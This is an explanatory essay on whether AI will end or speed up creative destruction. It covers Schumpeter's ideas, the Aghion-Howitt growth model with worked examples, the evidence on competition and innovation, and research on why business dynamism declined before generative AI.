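# Creative Destruction and Artificial Intelligence: Whether Automation Ends or Speeds the Replacement of Old Firms by New Ones

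## What creative destruction means, and what it would be for AI to end it

Creative destruction is growth in which innovations make existing products, methods or firms obsolete. In recorded music, cassettes replaced vinyl records, compact discs replaced cassettes, and downloads and then streaming replaced compact discs. Dalton and Logan (2024) introduce the idea with this example in *Creative Destruction*. They credit the phrase first to the German economist Werner Sombart, though the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made it famous in 1942. Half a century later, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a formal model of growth based on the idea, for which they shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

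Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence will stop creative destruction, speed it up or turn it into something else. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some is about what the term covers. People can apply it to an office that replaces clerks with software, a wave of layoffs or a boom in one-person companies, but none of these is necessarily creative destruction.

### Schumpeter's definition

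Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942, third edition 1950) that capitalism cannot stand still. He thought the change came from within, through new consumer goods, new methods of production and transport, new markets and new forms of industrial organisation. Wars, population growth and monetary upheavals also affect the economy, but he denied that they were the main causes of this change.

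Schumpeter disagreed with economists who judged an industry by its prices at one moment. When they saw a few big firms, high prices and restricted output, they concluded that competition had failed. Schumpeter argued that the competition that matters comes from new products, technologies, sources of supply and types of organisation, and that it threatens the existence of established firms, whereas a price war only reduces their profits. He likened the first to a bombardment and the second to forcing a door.

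Schumpeter used retailing as his example. If a few more traditional shops open in a neighbourhood that already has several, each shop has fewer customers, the owners quietly agree to raise prices, and the public is worse off. He accepted that this happens, but thought the competition that matters in retailing comes from department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets.

Two other claims in the same chapter make the theory hard to test. Schumpeter held that the process takes decades to show its effects, so evidence from a single moment proves little. He also held that the mere threat of a new product changes behaviour: "It disciplines before it attacks." A firm alone in its market may work hard because it fears a product that nobody has built yet. That is plausible, but it means that a market in which no leader is ever displaced could be read as evidence for or against the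 theory.

### The entrepreneur and the large firm

Schumpeter described the innovator twice, some thirty years apart. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in German in 1911 and in English in 1934, the innovator is an entrepreneur who carries out a "new combination" of labour, materials and equipment. The term covers five cases: a new good or quality of good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry, such as the creation or break-up of a monopoly. A method counts as new if it is untried in that branch of business, even if it doesn't rest on a scientific discovery.

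Schumpeter distinguished the entrepreneur from the inventor. He thought that new possibilities are plentiful and often well known, and that the entrepreneur's contribution is to carry one out despite habit and opposition from the people it threatens. Entrepreneurs typically lack capital, so a bank lends them newly created money, which they use to outbid existing producers for workers and materials. The new business grows partly by drawing resources away from old ones. It also usually starts alongside the old firms rather than inside them. Schumpeter's example was the railways, which the owners of stagecoaches did not build.

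Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, describes what happens next in the 1911 version. At first the innovator earns a monopoly profit. Imitators notice the profit and copy the innovation, output rises, and the price falls towards the new, lower cost. Firms still using the old method, which had been breaking even, make losses at the new price and either modernise or close. Competition eventually eliminates the innovator's extra profit too. Economists use the term innovation rent for this temporary profit, which lasts until somebody imitates or replaces the innovator.

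Schumpeter's 1942 book gives the leading role to big companies. It traces the most conspicuous improvements in ordinary people's budgets to large firms, which can pay for research departments and protect long investments from being wrecked halfway. Patents, secrecy, long contracts and prices high enough to write off a plant quickly all look like restrictions to an official who examines them at one moment. Schumpeter compared them to the brakes that allow a car to be driven fast. His main example was the American car industry, which many firms entered after about 1916. Most had gone by 1925, and three survivors came to hold over 80 per cent of sales. He saw no obvious reason to think that perfect competition would have produced better or cheaper cars, but he did not test this. He also conceded that a cartel covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress, and said his argument was not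 a case against regulation as such.

Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, argues convincingly that Schumpeter did not change his mind after moving to the United States and seeing its corporations. The English text of the earlier book comes from a 1926 revision, five years before the move. In it, Schumpeter already wrote that the growth of great combines makes innovation increasingly the internal business of a single organisation. He also counted salaried managers as entrepreneurs if they carried out new combinations, and held that founders stop being entrepreneurs once they settle down to running what they have built. He forecast in both books that innovation would become routine. In a later essay he added that many would-be entrepreneurs prefer promotion inside an existing corporation to founding a firm.

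So the entrepreneur of 1911 and the corporation of 1942 perform the same function in different settings. For the argument about AI, this means that innovation by giant companies is compatible with creative destruction, unless nothing new can bring one of those companies down.

### Four neighbouring notions

A firm can survive after its product becomes obsolete. Sony, whose Walkman played cassettes, designed the compact disc with Philips and stayed in business after the cassette died out. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) classify such cases by who owned the replaced product. If a firm improves on a rival's product and takes over its market, they call it creative destruction. If it improves on its own product, they call it "own innovation", and if the product replaces nothing, a new variety. One product can fit more than one category. In slides on the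 same work, Garcia-Macia and colleagues (2017) list the Boeing 777 as creative destruction when compared with the Airbus A340, and as an improvement of Boeing's own line when compared with the 747. The example also shows that incumbents (firms already established in a market, as Boeing was) can cause creative destruction, as well as entrants.

The dispute over AI concerns this narrower sense, in which one firm takes a market position from another. If established firms used AI to improve their own products every month and never lost a customer to a challenger, many products would become obsolete, but the leading firms would stay the same. "Displacement" means an established firm's loss of its position to a rival.

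Automation changes how work gets done, but it can leave the ranking of firms in an industry unchanged. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, expect AI to automate or assist parts of nearly all American jobs. If all the firms in an industry buy the same tool in the same year, costs and perhaps prices fall, but no firm gains on the others. The first firm to use a new method may well be an innovator in Schumpeter's sense, while firms that adopt it much later to survive are imitators.

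Job turnover is different from creative destruction, and its measured level depends heavily on what one counts. Deming and colleagues track each occupation's share of American jobs, and find that these shares changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since their data begin in 1880. Yet in those years Amazon displaced Borders and independent bookshops, and Google displaced newspapers, two examples given by Garcia-Macia and colleagues. A few famous cases do not show that displacement was high overall, but they do show that firms can lose out to rivals while the mix of occupations stays stable. Job flows between firms are a closer measure, and economists often use them as a proxy for creative destruction, but the proxy is imperfect because a company that improves its own product also hires.

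Bookkeeping illustrates the difference between automating tasks and displacing firms. Deming and colleagues report that back-office jobs such as billing and financial processing have more than halved as a share of American employment since 1990, but that figure doesn't show which firms gained or lost. Suppose a bookkeeping firm with ten clerks and 200 small-business clients buys AI software and does the same work with four clerks. It has automated tasks and cut six jobs, but it has displaced no other firm, because it still serves the same 200 clients. If it was the first in town to work this way, halves its fees and takes all the clients of the firm across the street, then one incumbent has carried out creative destruction against another.

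If a start-up begins selling bookkeeping software, which firm it displaces, if any, depends on who buys the software. If bookkeeping firms buy it, the start-up displaces their previous software supplier. If the 200 small businesses buy it and dismiss their bookkeeper, it displaces the bookkeeping firm, as the railway displaced the stage-coach. If the buyers used to keep their receipts in a shoebox, it has created a new variety without taking any firm's market.

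In the third case, one of the clerks leaves to work alone with an AI system and takes a dozen clients along. That adds one to the count of new businesses but not to the count of employer businesses, which have at least one paid employee. In Schumpeter's terms, it looks like one more shop of the same type. But if ten thousand such bookkeepers charged a third of the usual fee, the one-person practice would be a new way of organising the trade, and it could ruin the ten-clerk firm as the chain store ruined the corner shop. The registration of a new business looks the same in both cases, so one has to track where the clients go to tell which has happened.

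### Why the innovator's reward is also the problem

Aghion's Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025), puts a contradiction at the centre of the theory. Growth comes from a long chain of innovations, and entrepreneurs innovate because they hope for monopoly rents, but the winners can use those rents to prevent later innovations and keep new firms out. Aghion concludes that regulating a market economy is largely a matter of managing this contradiction. In a MoneyWeek interview, *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, he said that in practice, talented newcomers should always be free to enter and make money, but should not be free to use that money against those who come after them.

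An incumbent can also slow creative destruction without blocking anyone. The economist Ufuk Akcigit told Scientific American that new entrepreneurs have every incentive to produce a radical technology, but that they lose that incentive once they become incumbents.

Schumpeter argued that perfectly free entry into a new field may make it impossible for anyone to enter, since rivals would compete the profit away before the pioneer had recovered the cost. By his account, about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s ran at a loss, at zero profit or at profits too small to have justified the effort, and the hope of a rare, enormous profit helped to explain why their owners had tried. He thought that without state protection the winners could hold a monopoly position only by "alertness and energy", whereas Aghion fears that they can hold it by other means.

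That disagreement is about how long rents last, and AI could shorten or lengthen them. If a rival can use AI tools to copy a new product in a week, the rent may be too short to be worth pursuing. But an incumbent's rent may last a very long time if every challenger has to buy access to AI from it.

### Four questions that data can answer

As Dalton and Logan point out, economists have no single accepted statistic for creative destruction. Akcigit, in *Creative destruction in economic growth*, describes the modern theory as one of experimentation, rivalry, entry and reallocation, and these do not have to rise and fall together. The question about AI is easier to handle in four parts:

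1. Do more firms enter? The usual measure is the entry rate, meaning new firms in a year as a share of all firms. It can rise on the strength of corner shops alone.
2. Do they displace incumbents? This needs evidence that established firms are losing customers or market share to rivals. Even then the public may gain little, if the newcomer is only slightly better and most of its profit is business taken from somebody else.
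3. Do resources move to better firms? Reallocation is the movement of workers, capital and sales from some firms to others. It helps growth when the firms that receive them are the more productive ones.
4. Does growth rise? The relevant figure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, taken together. It can climb without a single new firm, if incumbents improve what they already sell.

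AI would end creative destruction if established firms stopped losing their positions to anything new. This could happen during a boom, so strong growth would not rule it out, and neither would a rise in business registrations. Because Schumpeter's process runs over decades, a few years of data on generative AI can show at most a direction.

Three accounts predict different answers to the four questions. In the closure account, a few owners of AI models and platforms keep challengers out, so fewer firms enter or the entrants displace nobody, whether growth rises or falls. Aghion holds a conditional version of this view. In Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE*, he calls AI "a fantastic source of growth" that would become a barrier if a few companies such as Google and Microsoft monopolised it. In the acceleration account,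 cheap AI lowers the cost of starting and running a firm, more challengers arrive, incumbents fall faster, and the answer to all four questions is yes. In the automated innovation account, machines take over innovation itself, and growth may then rise even as the founding and failure of firms stops driving it.

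## How replacement produces growth in the Aghion-Howitt model

Whether AI closes markets, opens them or takes over innovation itself, its effect on growth depends on how replacing old firms with new ones produces growth. Aghion and Howitt began the standard model of this process at MIT in the autumn of 1987 and published it in 1992. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025), they shared half of the 2025 economics prize "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who studied why technological progress became continuous after the Industrial Revolution.

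Growth in rich countries is fairly steady, even though firms constantly open and close. Output in Britain and Sweden has grown by around 1.5 per cent a year for two centuries, with few long interruptions. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper for general readers, reports that over 10 per cent of American companies close each year and about as many open. Aghion and Howitt's model explains how this turnover can generate steady growth.

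### From single innovations to a growth rate

*What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) gives a compact version of the model. At any moment, one firm makes the best version of an input used by producers of final goods. An innovator who improves on it can offer a better input at the same labour cost, and so takes the whole market. The old firm's knowledge survives because the next researcher starts from the best version in use, whoever made it.

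Each innovation multiplies productivity by a factor γ (gamma), which is greater than 1. If γ is 1.1, the new input is 10 per cent more productive than the old one. The amount of labour in research is z, and λ (lambda) measures how productive that research is, so innovations arrive at an average rate of λz a year. They arrive at random, and the chance of one next week doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came.

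In a short period of length dt, an innovation arrives with probability λz·dt, and when it does, the logarithm of output rises by ln γ. The average growth rate is therefore:

g = λz ln γ

If each innovation multiplies productivity by γ = 1.1 and one arrives every five years on average (λz = 0.2), growth averages λz ln γ ≈ 0.2 × 0.095, or about 1.9 per cent a year.

If γ is only 1.02 but an innovation arrives every year, growth is about 2.0 per cent, almost the same, although the leading firm is replaced five times as often. Aghion and his co-authors list a positive correlation between turnover and growth as a prediction of the model. It holds only for innovations of a given size, so turnover is a poor guide to growth unless one also knows how much better the new firms are than those they replace.

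### What an innovation is worth

The owner of the best input earns a profit of π a year until somebody else innovates, and nothing after that. Over a short period dt, the owner collects π·dt, and with probability λz·dt loses an asset worth V. If r is the interest rate, V has to satisfy

rV = π − λzV, which gives V = π / (r + λz)

The replacement rate lowers an innovation's value as much as an equal increase in the interest rate would. With annual profit π = 1 and an interest rate r of 5 per cent, an innovation that could never be replaced would be worth 20. It is worth 4 at a replacement rate of 0.2 a year, and about 0.95, less than one year's profit, at a rate of 1.

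The longer a firm expects to lead its market, the more it is worth spending on research to take the lead, but more research by all firms shortens the time any firm can expect to lead. The amount of research settles where these two effects balance.

Outsiders do all the research in this version because a successful outsider gains all of V, while the incumbent would gain only the difference between V and the value of the position it already holds. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out this replacement effect in 1962. It gives a reason for Akcigit's remark that entrepreneurs lose the incentive to produce radical technology once they are incumbents.

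### Why better research tools raise growth in the basic model

Suppose AI doubles λ. If the same number of people stay in research, leaders last half as long and each innovation is worth much less. In the basic model, would-be innovators still don't give up, because of how the model determines z.

The economy has L units of labour, which people divide between production and research. They move between the two until an hour of either pays the same on average. Research pays λV, the chance of success times the prize, and production pays the wage. The incumbent charges a mark-up b over its wage cost, so its profit is b times its wage bill. Each innovation also raises wages by the factor γ. Together these conditions give

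z = (bγL − r/λ) / (1 + bγ)

Here λ appears only in the term r/λ, which shrinks as λ grows. Better research tools therefore draw more people into research.

The return to a researcher, λV, can also be written as π / (r/λ + z). Doubling λ doubles the chance of success but less than doubles the rate at which the prize is discounted, because the interest rate r does not change. If people did not discount the future, the two effects would cancel and research effort would stay the same. Growth would still double, because the same researchers would make twice as many innovations.

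Suppose L = 1, r = 5 per cent, γ = 1.1 and the mark-up is about 9 per cent, so that bγ = 0.1. If λ is 2.7, then 7.4 per cent of the workforce does research, an innovation arrives every five years, and growth is 1.9 per cent. If λ doubles to 5.4, the share in research rises only to 8.2 per cent, because an innovation is now worth two years of profit instead of four. Leaders last a little over two years, and growth rises to 4.2 per cent, mostly because each researcher innovates more often. The increase in the number of researchers adds very little.

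Faster growth in this model is not always better for the public. An innovator ignores the benefit to later innovators, who build on the work without paying for it, and this encourages too little private research. But the innovator also counts all of π as a gain, although most of it may be profit that the previous leader used to earn, since a product that is 2 per cent better can capture the entire market. This encourages too much research. Which effect is larger depends on the market, so in this model research subsidies are desirable in some cases and undesirable in others.

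### Close rivals and laggards

The basic model conflicts with the evidence in two ways. In the model, incumbents do no research, but in the United States they do much of it. Tougher competition also slows growth in the model, because it lowers the mark-up b, which lowers z. Yet several British studies in the 1990s found that firms facing more competition innovated more or raised productivity faster.

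Aghion and several co-authors therefore replaced leapfrogging with step-by-step innovation. In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can lead, because some of the leader's know-how is tacit and the laggard must rediscover it. The laggard can also catch up without research by copying, at a rate h. If the leader moved another step ahead, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind. The leader would gain nothing from the extra step, so it does no research.

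Suppose a firm with better technology than its only rival earns 9 a year and the rival earns nothing. If the two have equal technology, they earn 4.5 each when they collude perfectly and nothing when they fight over prices. A firm that pulls ahead of an equal rival therefore gains 4.5 a year if they had been colluding and 9 if they had been in a price war. So tougher competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more, which economists call the escape-competition effect.

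By contrast, tougher competition tends to make laggards give up, which is called the discouragement effect. A laggard that catches up becomes one of two level firms, and it earns 4.5 a year if they collude and nothing in a price war. The effect is weaker for patient firms, because drawing level also gives a laggard the chance to lead later.

Which effect dominates depends on how many industries are level, and competition changes that number. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and stay level for a long time, so most industries are level and more competition increases innovation. As competition becomes fierce, one firm in a level industry quickly pulls ahead and the laggard rarely catches up, so most industries are no longer level and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an inverted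 U.

The inverted U appears only for some parameter values. In the model, more competition always reduces innovation if copying is slow enough and always increases it if copying is fast enough.

### Does the inverted U exist?

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for the curve in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, so a value of 1 means no profit beyond costs. Patenting peaked at a value of about 0.95, close to the middle of the sample. By their preferred estimate, an industry at 0.90 would produce over a third fewer patents than one at the peak.

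Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives out rivals, so the researchers used changes in competition that came from government policy: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by the British competition authority. The curve kept its shape. Two other predictions of the model held: the gap between leaders and followers was wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were close together. When the researchers measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they found the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

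Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the curve. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, used the same dataset and found a break in the early 1980s. More competition went with more innovation before the break, but there was no relationship afterwards. The suggested cause is the creation in 1982 of a specialised American appeals court for patents. This is plausible because the British study counted patents at the American patent office. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied listed American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship, using exchange-rate movements as an outside source of changes in competition. Hashmi reconciled the British and American results by adapting the model, assuming that British industries had more firms with similar levels of technology, which made the escape-competition effect stronger there. The data supported that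 assumption, though differences in the samples could also explain the contrast.

After the Nobel prize brought the paper new scrutiny, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the scatter of points looks like a curve flattening out, with no visible fall. The original analysis had fitted a quadratic, a curve that has to turn down somewhere. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve and partly accepted the original finding. He estimated a probability above 99 per cent that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, but this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also remained worried that profit margins are a rough measure of competition, and patents a rough measure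 of innovation.

The evidence for the two separate effects is better than the evidence for one universal curve. Aghion and his co-authors cite a 2009 study of how incumbents in more than 5,000 British lines of business responded when technologically advanced foreign firms entered. Productivity growth rose with entry among incumbents near the technological frontier and fell among those far behind it, which is fairly direct evidence of both effects. The inverted U is based on data from British listed firms in two unusual decades, so using it to infer where an industry full of AI users stands today would be rash.

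### Where AI enters the model

AI could raise λ, the productivity of research. In the basic model this is a clear gain, but that model holds the size of each innovation fixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) lets firms choose how ambitious to be. In its model, an innovation combines existing ideas, as Edison combined the light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution network. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but earns more when it works. AI helps with every combination, especially distant ones, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm keeps its monopoly for less time.

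Bazzichi and colleagues find that firms may at first respond to AI by attempting larger innovations and then, once AI does enough of the research tasks, switch to small improvements that pay off before the next rival arrives. In the basic model, this switch means that the rate of innovation, λz, rises while the size of each improvement, γ, falls. Growth may keep rising because improvements are so frequent, or it may rise and then decline. This result comes from one model under specific conditions. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work they summarise, finds the reverse order, with moderately capable AI favouring small steps and only very capable AI favouring large ones.

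Early evidence from science is mixed, and it doesn't measure what firms do. By one count, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. But after the release of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, scientists did more basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

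AI could also make it cheaper to start a firm. In the basic model, the only cost of entry is the wage a researcher gives up, but a founder also needs software, legal advice and someone to answer customers. A lower cost makes more attempts worthwhile, which raises z and shortens the time a leader keeps its market. Growth rises by as much only if the extra entrants bring improvements as large as those of earlier ones. Since a slightly better product can capture the incumbent's whole profit, cheap entry could attract many firms with a small γ, as in the example where a leader is replaced every year and growth barely changes.

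Replacement also depends on how knowledge spreads from leading firms to their followers. The basic model assumes that this spread is instant and free, since every researcher starts from the best existing product. In practice it is neither. In his Nobel lecture, Aghion said slower diffusion helped explain why leading firms became more entrenched after 1980. An AI system that can explain a field's methods to a newcomer might reverse that slowdown.

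Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, expect AI to affect firms much as earlier information technology did. They draw on Salome Baslandze, who argued that computers helped firms learn from one another but also made it easier to take each other's business. Industries that depend on outside ideas, such as high technology, gained more from the learning than they lost to the rivalry, but the rivalry mattered more in self-contained industries such as textiles. If AI works the same way, activity should shift towards the industries that rely most on outside ideas.

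### Cheap copying

Knowledge that helps a follower catch up also helps it copy, which makes this part of the argument about AI the hardest to settle. The three economists single out reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by taking it apart. They argue that where imitation is rare, some AI-aided reverse engineering may stimulate innovation, because leaders who see a rival close behind have a reason to innovate again. But if imitation becomes too easy or quick, potential innovators expect to lose their reward at once and stop trying.

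To check this reasoning, the table applies the step-by-step model's formulas, from the 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues, to four speeds of copying. It assumes that γ is 1.1, level firms compete away all their profits, firms do not discount the future, and the model's unit of time is a year. The numbers are illustrative, and their pattern matters more than their levels.

| Average time for a laggard to copy the leader | Share of industries where the firms are level | Innovations a year by each level firm | Growth a year |
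|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 17% | 0.43 | 1.4% |
| 3.3 years | 44% | 0.22 | 1.8% |
| 1 year | 85% | 0.09 | 1.4% |
| 4 months | 98% | 0.03 | 0.6% |

As the argument predicts, growth first rises and then falls as copying gets faster, but the mechanism is slightly different. Firms level with their rivals innovate less as soon as copying becomes possible, because any lead they win will be shorter. Growth still rises at first because copying ends the long periods in which the leader does not innovate and the laggard struggles to catch up. More industries return to level competition, where both firms do research. Once nearly all industries are level, faster copying only reduces the reward for innovating, and growth falls.

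This result also depends on having two rivals that already know the trade. In the basic model, the leader does no research anyway, so copying has no such benefit and only lowers the value of an innovation. If copiers take away the profit at a rate of 0.2 a year, on top of a replacement rate of 0.2, that value falls from 4 to 2.2.

AI is making easy copying a practical concern rather than a speculative one, at least in software. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) argues that AI makes it much easier to rebuild a program from a description of what it does. It forecasts working clones soon after a product's launch, unauthorised versions with new features, and mashups of existing products. The incentive to be first would weaken, but improving on what others have made would become easier. The paper does not treat the weaker incentive as a reason to abandon the present legal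 system.

The same paper expects software vendors to respond to copying by moving functions into the cloud, where a rival cannot take the program apart. Aghion, Jones and Jones also conjectured in 2017 that inventors who fear instant imitation may rely on secrecy instead of patents, since a patent publishes the invention. Either response would protect the innovator's profit but stop followers from learning, so AI could slow the spread of knowledge that it seemed likely to speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones also thought innovators might leave crowded product lines for new ones, where there is nothing to copy yet. That could raise growth if new lines contribute more than refinements of old ones.

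In the step-by-step model, competition and patents reinforce each other because competition reduces the profit firms earn without innovating, while patents protect the profit they earn by innovating. As some support for this, the 2013 survey by Aghion and colleagues reports that the European single market increased innovation in countries with strong patent protection, but not in those with weaker protection. Where AI makes patents easy to get around, the effect is like weakening them, so the same rise in competition could increase innovation less.

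In the earlier example from the basic model, AI doubled λ and raised growth from 1.9 to 4.2 per cent. But the same AI might also let copiers who do no research take over an innovator's market, at the same price and quality. If this happens at a rate of 0.27 a year, or after just under four years on average, growth falls back to 1.9 per cent. AI raises growth on balance only if copying is slower than that. Faster copying pushes growth below 1.9 per cent, and at a rate of 0.49 a year, or after about two years on average, nobody does research. Theory alone can't establish whether AI raises or lowers growth, because it doesn't determine how much AI speeds up invention relative to copying, or how far apart the firms in an industry were when AI arrived.

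## Why creative destruction slowed before generative AI

The share of American firms in their first year fell from 13 per cent in 1980 to 8 per cent in 2018. Peters (2024), in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism*, lists other changes over roughly the same period. The average firm grew from 20 employees to 24, and workers moved less often from shrinking firms to growing ones. Among listed companies, the average markup (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit) rose from about 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

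Creative destruction slowed before companies could buy generative AI, so generative AI did not cause the slowdown. But one of the main suspected causes is software, and AI is software. If custom software helped leading firms entrench themselves, AI could do the same on a larger scale. If something else caused the slowdown, it is a poor guide to what AI will do.

Any explanation must also account for why productivity growth rose before it fell. In manufacturing, trade and services, total factor productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year from 1988 to 1995, 2.1 per cent from 1996 to 2005 and 0.4 per cent from 2006 to 2019, according to *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022). Companies also kept trying to innovate. Corporate research spending rose by 65 per cent as a share of GDP over thirty years, according to *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible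 Economy* (De Ridder, 2019).

### How often leading firms lose their place

Leading firms also became less likely to be displaced, which a falling entry rate alone does not prove. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) ranked the firms in each industry by sales and calculated the chance that a firm in the top four would no longer be there four years later. This chance rose for several decades after 1970, then dropped sharply after 2000. It fell from over 20 per cent to around 10 per cent, according to James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, quoted in the business newsletter Enterprise. For banks, the rate fell from 14.9 per cent in the 1990s to 10.1 per cent in the 2010s, and Bessen (2023) reports similar declines in insurance, healthcare and medical devices.

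The entry rate of new firms was already falling in the 1980s and 1990s, while the rate at which leading firms lost their positions was still rising. A single cause is therefore unlikely to explain both trends.

Bessen and his co-authors looked for what had changed around 2000 and found that firms were spending much more on software developed for their own use. American companies outside the software business spent $19 billion on it in 1985 and more than $240 billion a year by the time of Bessen's account in *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* (Becker's Hospital Review). The top four firms in each industry had raised their spending eightfold since 2000. Most of this spending was outside Silicon Valley. Bessen (2021) notes in *Unlocking Frontier Technology* that the Big Tech industries employ only a small part of the country's software developers. According to Michel's summary of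 the full paper, acquisitions by top-four firms had peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 a year, and lobbying expenses showed no relation to how long leaders lasted.

Walmart and Amazon use their own systems to manage inventory and deliver faster, and manufacturers tailor design software to their own products. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen and colleagues conclude that investments in such software can account for most of the fall in displacement and that the relationship appears to be causal. But causation may also run the other way, because a firm that feels secure can afford bigger software projects.

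The ranking would also miss outsiders ruining an entire industry if its four largest firms stayed in the same order. Bessen and colleagues mention newspapers as an industry threatened by new technology. A newer measure, from *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by comparing each firm's description of its technology with the patents of other firms. Firms that score high on this measure later lose profits, revenue and employment. The ranking is still a fair measure of whether leaders lose their position to rivals in their own industry.

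### Software that lets incumbents undercut better products

An inventory system costs a company a lot to develop and maintain, but almost nothing to use in one more shop. It also lowers the cost of each sale. Economists call such software, along with data and know-how, intangible inputs. De Ridder estimates that fixed costs at listed American firms rose from 13 to 23 per cent of total costs between 1979 and 2015.

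In the basic Aghion-Howitt model, a firm with a better product takes the whole market. De Ridder's model adds firms that differ in how well they use intangible inputs, so an incumbent with an older product can survive by cutting its price. Suppose the incumbent's software keeps its cost per unit at $85. A challenger has a product that is 10 per cent better but costs $100 to make. The incumbent can profitably charge $90, which makes its product better value than the challenger's at $100. The challenger would need a product about 18 per cent better to win. Smaller improvements never reach the market, and other firms that expect this do less research.

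To estimate the size of the effect, De Ridder starts with an economy in which all firms use intangibles equally well, and then lets 7.9 per cent of new firms use them at a 26 per cent lower cost. Growth rises at first, because these heavy users cut costs in every market they enter, and because entry increases when each newcomer has a chance of being one of them. After eight years, growth peaks at 1.6 per cent a year. By then the heavy users hold many markets, so an ordinary newcomer often has to compete with one. Entry declines, and within twenty years growth is below its original level.

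In De Ridder's model, long-run growth falls by 0.3 percentage points, while actual growth fell by 0.9 points. The average markup rises by 14.6 points, about half of the 27-point rise that De Ridder measures. The entry rate falls by 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 in the data, but De Ridder chose the share of heavy users to reproduce the fall in entry, so this match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

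The result for research is better evidence, because De Ridder did not fit the model to research spending. In the model, average research spending rises from 2.5 to 7.8 per cent of sales, while among listed American firms that do research it rose to 8.7 per cent. More research produces less growth in the model for two reasons. Heavy users do too much research and get diminishing returns, and some of the innovations that other firms make fail because an incumbent undercuts them. If the same researchers worked where they were most useful and no innovation failed this way, growth would be 1.43 per cent instead of 0.98.

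The model does much less well for France, where it produces a slowdown of 0.1 points out of an actual 1.3.

### Efficient firms that spread into more markets

Aghion and colleagues also blame technology, but through a different mechanism. In their model, some firms have a lasting efficiency advantage that rivals find hard to copy, such as Walmart's logistics. Each additional product line costs more to manage than the last, which keeps these firms from taking over every market. Information technology lowers that overhead cost, so the efficient firms expand. Productivity jumps, partly because they now make more of the economy's products and partly because they innovate to enter new lines.

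The slowdown comes later, as efficient firms spread and every firm's reward for innovating shrinks. The reward shrinks because the price an innovator can charge depends on who made the previous best version. With the values the researchers fitted to American data, an innovation improves quality by about 25 per cent, and efficient firms have an advantage of about 18 per cent. By the model's formulas, an ordinary firm that improves on another ordinary firm's product keeps about 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, before overhead. If it improves on an efficient firm's product, it keeps only 5 cents, since the old producer could come back at a low price. An efficient firm's profit also falls, from 32 cents when it improves on an ordinary firm's product to 20 when it improves on another efficient firm's.

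In the researchers' model, a 19 per cent fall in overhead costs reproduces the rise in the largest firms' share of sales from 46 to 58 per cent. This cost reduction accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 0.42-point fall in long-run growth, but for only about a quarter of the burst of growth between 1996 and 2005. If the researchers assume instead that the efficient firms' advantage increased by 4 per cent, the model produces a slowdown of 0.63 points, more than actually occurred.

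The overall effect on the public is less certain. In the 2022 version, lower overhead costs reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.12 per cent of consumption, but an earlier version, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2020), found a modest gain. Both results are close to zero, so the sign depends on the calibration.

The two software models also make different predictions that can be checked against data. In Aghion and colleagues' model, markups fall within each firm, and the average holds up only because sales move to firms with high markups. This is consistent with evidence that labour's share of revenue rose within firms, whereas De Ridder's model has constant markups within firms. But research spending rises in De Ridder's model, as measured spending did, and falls in Aghion and colleagues' model. Aghion and colleagues reply that official figures miss most research in trade and services.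 Their model also has a fixed number of firms, so it cannot explain the fall in the entry rate.

### Followers that learn less from leaders

In the step-by-step model, growth can fall if laggards find it harder to copy leaders. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) built a model of this general kind to compare several possible causes of the slowdown. They concluded that the main cause was a decline in the spread of knowledge from leading firms to laggards.

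As the gap between leading firms and laggards widens, laggards stop trying to catch up and leaders put less effort into staying ahead. Potential entrants stay away because the firms they would have to beat are further ahead. This explanation is attractive because one mechanism can produce lower entry, higher markups and slower growth.

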